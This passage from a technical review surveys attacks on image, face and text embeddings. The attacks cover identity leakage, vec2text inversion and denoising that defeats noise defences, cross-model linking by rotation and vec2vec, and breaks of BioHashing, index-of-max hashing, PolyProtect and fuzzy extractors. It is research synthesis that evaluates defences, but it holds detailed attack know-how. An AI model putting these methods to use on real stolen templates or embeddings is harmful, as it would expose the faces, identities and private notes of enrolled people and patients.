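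For each encoder, the researchers trained a simple linear map on pictures of 320 people to bring out any identity information. They used 80 other people to set a match threshold, with an intended false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and tested on a further 80. On pictures from CelebA, with the most training examples per person, the test recognised 19.8% of same-person pairs from CLIP embeddings, between 5.7% and 9.8% from the other three encoders, and 94.0% from ArcFace. These percentages are rough, because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 different-person pairs and a single false match would exceed the intended rate. On a second dataset, VGGFace2, with about 16,000 different-person pairs, the figures were 14.1% for CLIP, between 1.6% and 5.6% for the other encoders, and 79.6% for ArcFace.

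Recognising one same-person pair in five while accepting almost no pairs of strangers is far above chance. The leakage is still small compared with that of a face model, and George and colleagues call it minimal. Some of the signal may come from shared backgrounds rather than faces, since the encoders responded strongly to background.

Four inversion attacks did badly on the same encoders. Even at a lenient threshold, a face matcher accepted almost none of the faces rebuilt from general embeddings, compared with 67% to 100% of those rebuilt from face-model embeddings, depending on the attack. This is encouraging, but researchers developed all four attacks for face models, and a generator designed for CLIP might do better.

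The researchers also tried to remove the identity information. They found the directions U along which people's average embeddings differ most, 192 or 256 of them depending on the encoder, and deleted that part of every embedding z:

z′ = (I − UUᵀ) z

With CLIP embeddings, this cut recognition from 14.1% to 2.3% on VGGFace2 but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on CelebA. The paper's statement that linear access drops to near chance therefore does not hold for CLIP on CelebA. CLIP and the two DINO encoders kept at least 93% of their accuracy on ordinary image classification.

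### Guessing and correcting a text

Text is harder than an image to recover in one step, because a word cannot be slightly off in the way a pixel can. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, published in 2023 by John Morris and three colleagues, introduced vec2text, which recovers text by repeated correction. One language model makes a first guess from the stolen embedding e, and the attacker embeds that guess to get ê. A second language model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better version. The attacker embeds that version too and repeats the loop. The difference indicates the direction of the guess's error. Computing it requires embedding each guess, so an attacker who cannot query the embedding model cannot run the loop.

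The method recovered 92% of texts exactly in its strongest setting, where the texts were passages cut to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the embedding model was GTR-base, and the attack models had learned on text from the same dataset. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the experiment with the published attack models and got 94%. The attack's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the rate to 59%, and keeping several candidate texts at every round, instead of only the best one, raised it to 94%.

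The method's accuracy depends heavily on length. For an older OpenAI embedding model, the original work reported exact recovery of 60.9% of 32-token texts. The attack model for that length was never public, so Seputis and Langerak used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts exactly. On texts of about 81 tokens, both studies found about 8% exact recovery.

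They also embedded passwords from a real leak. The attack model for OpenAI embeddings, trained on ordinary web text, recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Embeddings can therefore retain strings that have no meaning. The attack model for GTR-base recovered none of the passwords.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR-base. They tested it on five kinds of text, using 800 samples of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows the share of samples that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing.

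| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

GTR-base fell from 92% in the 2023 experiment to 15% or less in this one, although the model was the same. The attack and the texts changed, so the lower numbers don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed up to five rounds of correction, where the earlier work had used 50, and kept only one candidate text per round. They trained their attack models on web passages and tested them on instructions, encyclopedia text and code. They also measured length in characters, not tokens. An attacker who ran more rounds and trained on similar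 texts would probably do better than the table suggests, but these results don't show by how much.

The high rate for health-related text also needs careful interpretation. The samples are prompts that contain words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not clinical notes, and many follow stock patterns that a language model can partly predict. The ranking of the three embedding models is based on one training run each, so it may not hold for other runs or attacks.

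Exact recovery is a strict measure, and researchers often add a softer one. On a similarity score that runs up to 100, reconstructions of the health-related prompts from OpenAI's model averaged 97.9. But a reconstruction can score very high and still get important details wrong. If a note reads "Mrs Novak takes 20 mg daily" and the attack returns "Mrs Nowak takes 50 mg daily", most of the sentence is right, but the name and the dose are wrong. An attack can also get the name right and garble the rest, which exact matching counts as a failure. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly, so their figures don't show how much personal information a thief would obtain.

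### Noise as a defence

The 2023 work also proposed a defence, which was to add a little random noise to every embedding before storing or releasing it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 in each number, search still worked almost as well and vec2text mostly failed. Seputis and Langerak confirmed the pattern on five datasets and found that rounding each number to 8 bits had a similar effect. On one dataset, rounding left search quality unchanged and cut the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with the original on a scale from 0 to 100, from 59.1 to 19.0. However, they did not train new attack models to cope with the rounding.

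*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who adapts to noise. It first explains why the correction loop breaks down. The stolen embedding contains noise, and so does the embedding of each guess, because the attacker obtains it through the same noisy service. The difference between the two embeddings contains both sets of noise. With 768-number embeddings and σ = 0.01, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39, which is much larger than the real difference once the guess is nearly right.

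They therefore clean the embeddings first. A denoising network h normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean examples, but here the attacker has only noisy ones, y. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, gets round this. The network minimises

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where d is the number of dimensions and div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. On average this equals the squared distance between h(y) and the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding appears nowhere in it. A network that simply copied its input would have a first term of zero and a divergence of d, for a total of dσ², exactly the noise it had failed to remove. The attacker has to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times, provided the service adds fresh noise each time.

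On GTR-base embeddings without noise, vec2text reached a BLEU score of 62.5. Noise lowered the score to 13.5, or to 19.2 when the attack models had been trained on noisy embeddings. The denoiser raised it to 48.8. On GTE-base, a model of a different design, the denoiser raised the score from 12.5 to 31.5, compared with 43.9 without noise. An attack trained for σ = 0.01 still scored 39.7 when the actual noise was twice as large. Wang and colleagues report no rate of exact recovery, so these results cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

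Noise this small gives no meaningful formal privacy guarantee. For a single addition of Gaussian noise, the privacy parameter μ is the distance between two possible embeddings divided by σ. Two unrelated texts whose embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles are √2 apart, which gives μ = 141, compared with 1.67 for typical differentially private training at ε = 8. Search keeps working because the noisy embeddings are still easy to tell apart, and an attacker can exploit this too. Much stronger noise would protect the text but also spoil the search.

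### Whose data an inversion exposes

Operators of face systems and text search store embeddings instead of originals partly to protect privacy. In both fields, that protection has depended on what the attacker can query and how hard they try. Many experiments in both fields also lack a simple control. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, did not run their attack with the wrong embedding, or with none, to see how much of a stock phrase the language model would have produced anyway. A baseline like the 7.5% that Han and colleagues measured without their translation step makes a success rate easier to interpret.

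In a face system, the people at risk are those enrolled in it, and in a text database, they are the people the text is about and those who wrote it. The attacker doesn't need the embedding model's training data and isn't trying to recover it. Most of the face attacks used FFHQ, and the text attacks used public text collections. This data can still overlap with the embedding model's training data. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained their generator on a version of the face collection used to train two of the models they attacked. Model inversion attacks do target people in the training data, by trying to rebuild a typical face for each person a classifier has learned to identify.

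## Experiments that link one person's embeddings across models

If a thief steals a bank's face templates, the bank could switch to a new face model and make new templates for all its customers. The switch would not cancel the stolen templates if the thief could still connect them to the new ones. Two models give the same photograph quite different numbers, so the old and new templates would look unrelated, but researchers have found a simple way to connect them using some photographs embedded by both models. Researchers have also connected text embeddings from different models without any shared examples, but under favourable conditions.

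### Measuring linkability

Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, call two templates linkable to some degree if some method can show that they more likely come from the same face or finger than from different ones. The method is a linkage function, which is any program that takes two templates from different systems and returns a score s. An evaluator enrols the same people in several simulated systems, preferably more than five, and runs the function on pairs of templates from different systems. This gives two distributions of scores, p_same(s) for pairs from one person and p_diff(s) for pairs from two people. If the distributions are identical, the score doesn't help an attacker link templates, and if they don't overlap at all, it always shows whether two templates come from the same person.

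For a thief who starts out thinking both cases equally likely, the linkability at a score s is

D(s) = (p_same(s) − p_diff(s)) / (p_same(s) + p_diff(s))

or zero if this is negative. The global measure averages D(s) over the same-person pairs and lies between 0 and 1:

D_sys = ∫ p_same(s) · D(s) ds

Suppose the function returns only "high" or "low", and 50% of same-person pairs and 10% of different-person pairs score high. Then D(high) = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and D(low) = 0, so D_sys = 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33.

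Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend assuming equal odds, which is pessimistic, when the real odds are unknown. A thief who compares one stolen template with a database of 1,001 people, one of whom is the right person, starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. The general formula multiplies the ratio p_same/p_diff by these odds and counts a score as linkable only if the result exceeds 1. In the example, a high score has a ratio of 5, so the result is 0.005 and the linkability is zero. Even so, a high score raises the chance that a template belongs to the right person from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

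The average can also be low even when a few people are badly exposed, as the AUC can in membership tests. If a thief could link 1% of same-person pairs with certainty, and the other 99% scored like different-person pairs, D_sys would be only 0.01.

The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the linkage function. Gomez-Barrero reports that the measure is part of the ongoing revision of the testing standard ISO/IEC 30136, but warns that a scheme can withstand one linkage function and fail against another. A low value may only mean that the evaluator chose a poor linkage function. The measure also compares only two templates at a time. *On Measuring Linkability of Multiple Protected Biometric Templates Using Maximal Leakage* (Shahreza, Shkel and Marcel, 2024) proposes a measure for several templates at once.

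### Retraining as revocation

In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) argue that a bank can revoke a stolen template just by training the same face model again. They trained ten copies of each of three networks, using the same photographs and settings for every copy. The copies of the largest conventional network were almost equally accurate, averaging 97.49% on five standard tests with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. Copies of a newer design, the vision transformer, varied more.

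The researchers then took pairs of photographs of the same person and embedded each photograph with a different copy. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is one minus the cosine distance. For all 45 pairs of the ten copies, even the highest same-person similarity was below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. That threshold was 0.38 in the example they discuss.

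In the proposed scheme, the system records which copy each customer uses. After a theft, it assigns the affected customer to another copy and makes a new template from an archived or new photograph. No other customer has to re-enrol. Training a copy took 10 to 18 hours on four graphics cards, so the supply of new templates is practically unlimited.

The experiment shows that the new system would reject a thief who submitted stolen embeddings unchanged. This protection is useful but much weaker than unlinkability. If every same-person pair scored 0.2 across copies and every different-person pair scored 0.1, nobody would pass a threshold of 0.38, but D_sys would be 1. Bhatta and colleagues also tested only one linkage function, direct comparison. They argue that linking would be highly difficult without detailed knowledge of how the model was trained, but they did not test an attacker who tries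 to convert one copy's embeddings into another's.

A direct comparison is likely to give low scores even if two copies have learnt exactly the same arrangement of faces. The training loss for such a model depends on the angles between arrows. If Q is a rotation applied to every arrow, then (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v, so the angles and the loss stay the same. Training therefore favours no particular orientation, and the one a copy ends up with depends largely on its random starting weights. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.04 of zero.

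### Rotating one model's faces onto another's

If two models differ mainly by a rotation, a thief can estimate it from examples. The thief embeds the same photographs with both models, subtracts each model's average embedding, and stacks the results as the rows of two matrices, X for the old model and Y for the new one. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix W that brings the first set closest to the second without changing any lengths or angles:

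minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The solution comes from a standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then W = UVᵀ.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the old model places Anna at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1), while the new one places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps the first pair of points onto the second. If a thief has stolen Carla's old template, (0.6, 0.8), the thief can apply the same turn to predict that the new model will place her near (−0.8, 0.6), without ever having seen her new template.

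Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a person's embeddings can be linked across four face models with different training and designs. They fitted a map from one model's embeddings to another's on 70% of the people in a dataset and tested it on the other 30%. For each photograph, they took the embedding from one model and searched for the most similar embedding from the other. When they used ArcFace embeddings of the LFW faces to search AdaFace embeddings, the top result was the right person 0.20% of the time without the map and 99.62% with it.

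The search behind that figure, as the paper describes it, includes the second model's embedding of the same photograph, so a top result could be a match between two embeddings of one picture. A thief would face the same situation if a bank made its new templates from archived photographs, a possibility Bhatta and colleagues allow for, but would have a harder task if customers supplied new photographs.

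A second test, of whether two photographs show the same person, is closer to this harder task. At a false match rate of 1%, the aligned embeddings matched 96.7% of same-person pairs on LFW, compared with 0.8% without alignment. If a pair is equally likely to show one person or two, the 96.7% and 1% rates are enough to put D_sys at 0.95 or more when the linkage function is "rotate, then compare". The match rate after alignment was 68.4% on CFP, a smaller collection from which the test used ten frontal pictures of each of 500 people. A false match rate of 1% is high for a bank, so these results are stronger evidence that a thief can link databases than that a thief can log in.

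The thief's example photographs don't have to closely resemble the customers' photographs. When Rubab and colleagues fitted the rotation on the CFP pictures and tested it on LFW, the top result was still right 99.0% of the time. The revocation proposal uses copies of one network trained on the same data, which they did not test. Such copies should be easier to align than models that differ in their data and training methods, but that is an inference.

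McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues had already reported much the same result for ten face networks in *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021). At a false match rate of 1%, the networks recognised on average 96% of same-person pairs when both embeddings came from the same network. When the embeddings came from two different networks, the average was 91% after a rotation and 95% after a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. These maps were fitted on 11,856 photographs. Using only 256 gave nearly as good results for many pairs of networks, but much worse results for some.

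McNeely-White and colleagues also linked real-world face embeddings sent by two participants in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The team had no access to the images or the models. Random identifiers showed which embeddings came from the same image, and the team used these pairs, without names, to fit a map between the two models. They could then use the map to link faces across the models. The paper gives no success rate for this case.

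A thief who moves an embedding into another model's space can use the tools built for that model. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) describes a linear map from the embeddings of face models to those of general image encoders such as CLIP. The map takes a few seconds to fit on an ordinary processor. Image generators that accept CLIP embeddings can then draw the face, and comparing the mapped embedding with embedded text can suggest a name.

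The general encoders are harder to align with each other. In the experiments by Rubab and colleagues, pairs of these encoders matched on average 31.6% of same-person LFW pairs at a false match rate of 1%. At a false match rate of 0.1%, most pairs of encoders matched fewer than 15%. Their embeddings contain less information about identity, and rotating the embeddings cannot add more.

### Translating text embeddings without matching examples

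A thief who copies a database of text embeddings may not know which model produced them, and would then be unable to make matching examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for this case. It needs a large set of vectors from the unknown model and another set from a model the thief can use, but the two sets can come from entirely different texts.

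The attacker trains a network F that translates vectors from the unknown model's space into the known one, and a network G that translates them back. Both pass through a shared intermediate space. Since there are no correct answers to learn from, the training relies on indirect conditions:

- A third network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and F learns to produce vectors that it cannot distinguish.
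- Translating a vector u there and back should return it, so G(F(u)) ≈ u.
- Two vectors should be as similar after translation as before, so F(u) · F(u′) ≈ u · u′.

The method works only if different models arrange texts in a similar pattern. For one pair of models, removing either the second or third condition cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained their translators on a million passages for each model, taken from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated the embeddings of other texts from the same collection and looked for the closest genuine embedding among 8,192 candidates. The closest one belonged to the same text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five text models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the same older language model. Their embeddings matched each other at least 99%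 of the time without translation, so an operator who switched from one to another would barely affect the matching.

The translators did worse on unfamiliar text. On medical records, they found the right match in only 1% to 60% of cases when the two embedding models were built on different language models. Jha and colleagues also used the translated embeddings to guess diagnoses. For the same pairs of models, a list of ten guesses included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records. The range was 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with access to the right model. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model judged that the reconstructed text revealed some information about the original in 80% of cases for the best pair of models. This measure is lenient, since a garbled sentence on the right topic can count.

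These medical results also depend on data that a stolen hospital database would not provide. The researchers trained the translators on a million question-and-answer passages embedded by the supposedly unknown model, then applied them to medical records. A thief who had only the hospital's vectors would have to train on those, together with public text on other subjects, and the experiments did not test this. The number of vectors matters too. For one pair of models, 10,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 1% correct matches, and 50,000 gave 81%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

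Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the translation networks with something close to a rotation. The method sorts each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics, and measures how similar the cluster centres are to each other. If questions about football are close to questions about baseball and far from chemistry in one model, they probably are in the other as well. The program therefore looks for the matching π between clusters that makes the two tables of similarities, Sᴬ and Sᴮ, agree best:

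maximise Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

It repeats this 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matchings. It then pairs each vector with the average of 50 vectors from the other model that have similar positions relative to the clusters, and fits a rotation to these rough pairs with the Procrustes method. It uses the rotation to find better pairs, fits a better rotation to them, and repeats these two steps for many rounds.

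With about 26,000 vectors from each model, this method found the right match for 96% to 100% of texts across the same pairs of models. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. For one pair of models, the method often settled on a poorer solution, with about 90% of matches correct, until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. Both sets of vectors came from random halves of one text collection, which makes the clusters much easier to match than if one set came from a hospital's notes and the other from a thief's own texts.

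The text experiments match two embeddings of the same text, not embeddings of different texts about the same person. They are evidence that a thief could connect a stolen embedding of a doctor's note with the hospital's new embedding of that note, but they don't show that the thief could find the patient's other notes.

### What a thief needs after a model change

| Method | Matching examples | Vectors used | Access to the models |
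|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or linear map for faces (Rubab and colleagues; McNeely-White and colleagues) | Yes, but without names | From 256 pairs upwards | Both models, or embeddings of the same images from both |
| vec2vec for text (Jha and colleagues) | None | A million from each model; 50,000 from the unknown one worked for one pair | The known model only |
| mini-vec2vec for text (Dar) | None | About 26,000 from each model | The known model only |

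For faces, the hardest part is obtaining pairs of embeddings of the same person, one from each model. If both models are free to download, the thief can run any public photographs through both. If the bank trained its own model, the thief needs a copy of it, a service that returns its embeddings, or a second stolen database in which some entries clearly belong to people in the first. A few hundred customers with the same account number in both databases might be enough to fit a map that links the other customers' embeddings.

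A privately trained copy therefore gives some protection as long as it stays secret. Its unknown orientation is in effect a key, but a poor one, because everyone enrolled with that copy shares the key, every device that computes templates has to contain the copy or send photographs to a server that does, and a few hundred leaked pairs can be enough to recover the key.

A thief who can invert a customer's old template may not need to link it to the new one. The customer's face has not changed, so the thief can rebuild it from the old template and show it to the new system. In the inversion experiments by Shen and colleagues, other face models accepted most of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates. Bhatta and colleagues assume that inversion requires precise knowledge of the model, but the old model may well be public. Their scheme relies on checks that the camera is seeing a live person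 to stop attacks with a rebuilt face.

Switching to a new model therefore does not by itself make face templates cancelable. It stops a thief from reusing stolen templates directly, but a bank would also need a protection that attackers cannot learn from examples, such as encryption or a secret key for each customer. Revocation hardly applies to text, because a hospital that re-embeds its notes with a new model does not change the vectors already stolen. Anyone who can use the old model can still try to recover the notes from those vectors.

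## Attacks on protected and cancelable templates

How much a thief can do with stolen cancelable templates depends mostly on whether the thief also has the secret keys used to transform them. ISO/IEC 30136, the international standard for testing template protection, therefore describes several kinds of attacker, which Gomez-Barrero summarises. A naive attacker can try out the system but doesn't know how it works and has no large collection of faces. A collision attacker has a large collection of faces and a similar system to run them through. A general attacker knows the whole scheme and holds protected templates. In the strictest version of this model, called full disclosure, the attacker also has the secret keys.

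Full disclosure is realistic wherever keys and templates are stored on the same device. Aid agencies often register people on phones in places without internet access, so anyone who takes a phone may get everything on it. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues assume full disclosure for this reason in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*. They cite Afghanistan, where the Taliban used biometric devices left behind by the US Army to identify civilians who had dealt with the Army.

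### Replacing a BioHashing template

BioHashing is a cancelable scheme that reduces an embedding to a string of bits. The customer's key generates random vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, and bit i of the template is

cᵢ = 1 if x · bᵢ > τ, otherwise 0

where x is the embedding and τ is a fixed threshold. Two templates match if few of their bits differ.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, τ is zero, and Anna's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Her key generates the vectors (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, −1). The products are −0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, so the bank stores 011. A new photograph of Anna with the embedding (0.63, 0.78) gives the same three bits. After a theft, the bank gives her a new key, which generates (1, 1), (3, −1) and (1, −2). The products are now 1.4, 1.0 and −1.0, and her new template is 110. The stolen template no longer matches. (Real templates have hundreds of bits, and the vectors are at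 right angles to each other.)

BioHashing's designers meant customers to carry their keys on a token, as a second factor alongside the face. A thief who steals only the database then lacks the vectors needed to interpret the bits. If the bank keeps the keys next to the templates, or the thief copies the token, the thief can interpret them. From Anna's first template and key, the thief can work out that her second number is larger than her first but less than twice as large. Her arrow, which lies at 53°, must therefore be between 45° and 63°. The thief can pick any vector in that range, such as (1, 1.5), and the system will accept it.

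That vector also gives 110 under Anna's new key. A thief who gets the new key can therefore still pass as Anna without having seen her new template. The new key changes what the template records about her face, but the thief already knows roughly where her embedding lies.

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Security Risk of Cancelable Biometrics*, tested this on ArcFace embeddings of 158 people. Their program starts with 200 candidate vectors, keeps those whose bits are closest to the stolen template, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. With 500-bit templates, systems using new keys accepted 80% to 86% of the resulting vectors, compared with about 5% of ordinary impostors. With four stolen templates per person, the rate was 96%. Shorter templates leaked less but recognised people badly. At 16 bits, the attack succeeded 28% of the time, but the system also accepted 24%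 of ordinary impostors.

The attack needs the keys of both the old and the new system, and Dong and colleagues say that it fails if the keys stay secret. It produces a vector rather than a photograph, so the thief must either bypass the camera and feed the vector directly into the system or use embedding inversion to turn it into an image of a face.

### Index-of-max hashing

Index-of-max hashing seems to store even less information about the embedding. In its main version, the system uses the key to generate 300 groups of 16 random vectors. It multiplies the embedding by each vector in a group and records only which product is largest, so the template is a list of 300 numbers from 1 to 16. The scheme's designers argued that it would resist attackers who knew the key. They estimated that a false login would take 2⁴² operations for this version and 2²⁵² for a second version, which shuffles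 the embedding's numbers instead of using random vectors.

Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019), in *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, did it in seconds on a desktop computer for both versions. If the template says that vector 5 won in the first group, then

wⱼ · x ≤ w₅ · x for each of the other 15 vectors wⱼ in that group

All 300 groups together give 4,500 of these linear inequalities. The experiment used fingerprint embeddings of 299 numbers, so the attacker has 299 unknowns to solve for. Standard linear programming software finds a vector that satisfies every inequality. That vector produces exactly the stolen template, so the system accepts it at any threshold.

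The researchers then gave each of 100 people a new key and a new template, and submitted the old vectors under the new keys. On average, 44.6% of the 300 positions matched the new template, and the lowest match was 17.7%. Every attempt passed, because the designers had set thresholds of 1% and 6%. Those thresholds are very lenient, since two unrelated templates match at about 6% of positions (one in 16) by chance. But even the lowest match exceeds the 12% threshold that Dong and colleagues used for the same scheme on faces.

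The scheme also failed on unlinkability. Its designers had compared templates made with different keys and found that the scores for pairs from the same person largely overlapped with those for pairs from different people. Atighehchi and colleagues instead computed an approximate vector from each template and compared the vectors. When two templates were equally likely to come from the same person or from different people, they correctly identified which was the case 97% of the time for the main version of the scheme and 83% for the second.

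Recovering the exact fingerprint features remained infeasible, requiring about 2³⁴³³ operations. The designers had relied on a similarly large figure to show that the scheme was irreversible, but an attacker needs only an approximation of the features to log in or link two databases.

Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025) still use the scheme in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*. They chose it and BioHashing because earlier work had validated both as irreversible and unlinkable, but they warn that such evaluations may overstate protection. In case keys are stolen, they delete the parts of the embedding that best predict sex, age and ethnicity before applying the transform. With the keys stolen, this made estimates of these attributes less accurate without making recognition worse.

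### PolyProtect on phones in Ethiopia

PolyProtect replaces groups of numbers in an embedding with the values of a polynomial. Each person gets seven secret whole-number coefficients c, between −100 and 100, and a secret ordering e of the exponents 1 to 7. The first number of the protected template is

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₇v₇^e₇

where v₁ to v₇ are the first seven numbers of the embedding. The second number comes from another group of seven, which may overlap with the first. With no overlap, 512 numbers become 74, and a thief who knows the coefficients and exponents has 74 equations for 512 unknowns. With an overlap of six there are 506 equations, almost enough to determine the embedding.

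Stragapede and colleagues at the identification company Simprints, the Idiap research institute and the Red Cross chose PolyProtect because it is fast enough for cheap phones and has public code. They tested it on photographs of 942 people from an aid project in Ethiopia. The table's match rates are the share of same-person pairs recognised at a false match rate of 0.01%. The last column shows how often a numerical equation solver recovered an embedding close enough to match the original at the same threshold. The solver was given the coefficients and exponents, and started from guesses based on other people's embeddings.

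| Overlap | Numbers stored | Match rate, parameters secret | Match rate, parameters stolen | Embeddings recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 512 | 94.3% | – | – |
| 0 | 74 | 93.4% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 170 | 95.7% | 92.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 254 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 506 | 96.4% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

An overlap of four looks like a good compromise, because the solver never succeeded at that setting and accuracy falls by about two percentage points if the parameters leak. At an overlap of five, however, the solver recovered 35% of embeddings at a false match rate of 0.1%.

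Protected templates can match better than unprotected ones because impostors normally have the wrong parameters, which lowers their scores. In the fingerprint test, on 119 people from a project in Ghana, the unprotected model had an equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of 40.2%, not far from the 50% of random guessing. PolyProtect without overlap lowered it to 7.1%. The rate rose to 40.8% when impostors had the victim's parameters, so nearly all of the protected system's ability to tell people apart came from keeping those parameters secret.

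Issuing replacements can also weaken PolyProtect. If the agency makes several templates from one stored embedding, each with different parameters, a thief who collects them can combine their equations. Three templates with an overlap of four give 510 equations, slightly more than one template with an overlap of six. Stragapede and colleagues found that recovery became more likely with each added template. Making each replacement from a new photograph should help because the equations would no longer agree exactly, but the researchers did not test this.

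On the linkability measure, from 0 to 1, the unprotected face embeddings scored 0.757 and the protected ones at most 0.078. Selecting the parameters more carefully lowered this to 0.062 with no overlap. The linkage function directly compared two protected templates, the same kind of test that index-of-max hashing had passed. A thief with the parameters could try to reconstruct something from each template before comparing, so these low scores don't show that the templates are unlinkable under full disclosure.

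### Fuzzy extractors and their helper data

A fuzzy extractor derives a repeatable secret from a face, so the system doesn't need to store a secret key. It stores a hash of the secret and helper data that lets it correct small differences between photographs. The scheme should remain secure even if someone steals the entire database.

Suppose the system protects a single number instead of a whole embedding. Anna's number is 37, and the system uses a grid of multiples of 10. The nearest grid point is 40, so it stores the offset, 3, as helper data, together with a hash of 37. At the next login her number is 39. The system adds 3 to get 42, rounds to 40, and subtracts 3 to get 37 again, so the hash matches. If somebody else's number is 58, the same steps give 57, and the hash does not match. Face schemes use grids in 8 or 24 dimensions, called lattices, and apply them to the embedding block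 by block.

The helper data depends on the embedding, so it can reveal information about it. An offset of 3 means that Anna's number is 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. The numbers in face embeddings are not spread evenly over a huge range, so the offset leaves less uncertainty than it would if they were. When an embedding's number is 4, the nearest grid point is 0 and the offset is −4, which is the number with its sign reversed. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, found a similar problem in an existing scheme called Facial-FE. The nearest points in its 8-dimensional lattice consist mostly of zeros, so the offsets contain much of the embedding.

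Choosing a random grid point instead of the nearest one does not solve this. If the system picks 70 for Anna's 37, the offset is 33. An attacker subtracts 30, the grid point nearest to 33, and recovers 3, the offset from the grid point nearest to Anna's value. In many dimensions the result is only approximate, but usually close.

To show that the leak exposes faces, Prabhakar and colleagues trained a diffusion model to reconstruct people's faces from the offsets. They trained their attack, PIPE, on pictures of 9,177 people from CelebA and tested it on 1,000 other people from each of three datasets. The face model FaceNet accepted as matches more than 99% of the reconstructions from the 8-dimensional version of Facial-FE, and 61% to 67% of those from two versions with a 24-dimensional lattice, one of them randomised. FaceNet accepts about 1% of strangers' photographs as matches.

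On the randomised version of Facial-FE, one earlier attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time and two others about 5%. Prabhakar and colleagues added the randomisation themselves, so these low figures don't apply to Facial-FE as its designers published it. On the original 8-dimensional version, the same three attacks succeeded 82% to 98% of the time. A large part of PIPE's advantage probably comes from undoing the randomisation before drawing the face.

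They also examined a scheme that hides the embedding x by adding a random lattice point: it publishes a random matrix A and the sum y = Ab + x, and keeps b secret. There is a matrix A₀ for which A₀A = 0, and multiplying by it removes the secret:

A₀y = A₀x

With 180-number embeddings, one enrolment gives 120 equations, which is too few to solve for x. Two enrolments of the same embedding are enough, so here too, replacing a template without taking a new photograph helps the thief. The attack recovered all 1,000 embeddings exactly.

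### Rounding first

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, that has no offsets. It rounds each block of 24 numbers to the nearest lattice point, hashes the result, and stores only the hashes and the public random values that went into them. The template has 21 blocks, and the system accepts a face if at least four hashes match.

The method makes recognition less accurate. In the example with multiples of 10, Anna's 37 rounds to 40, but a later reading of 34 rounds to 30 and fails, even though an offset of 3 would have corrected it. On CelebA, the share of same-person pairs recognised fell from 91.1% to 83.5%, and the false match rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. On the two other datasets, the false match rate rose to about 5%. Taking several photographs at login and using the majority result brought the recognition rate to over 92% and the false match rate to under 2%.

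PIPE did no better against Snapper-FE than a stranger's photograph would. Snapper-FE also has a security proof, which assumes that each block is hard to predict even for someone who knows the earlier blocks. The researchers used 32-bit hashes, for which the theorem requires at least 30 bits of unpredictability per block. They left measuring this unpredictability on real faces to future work.

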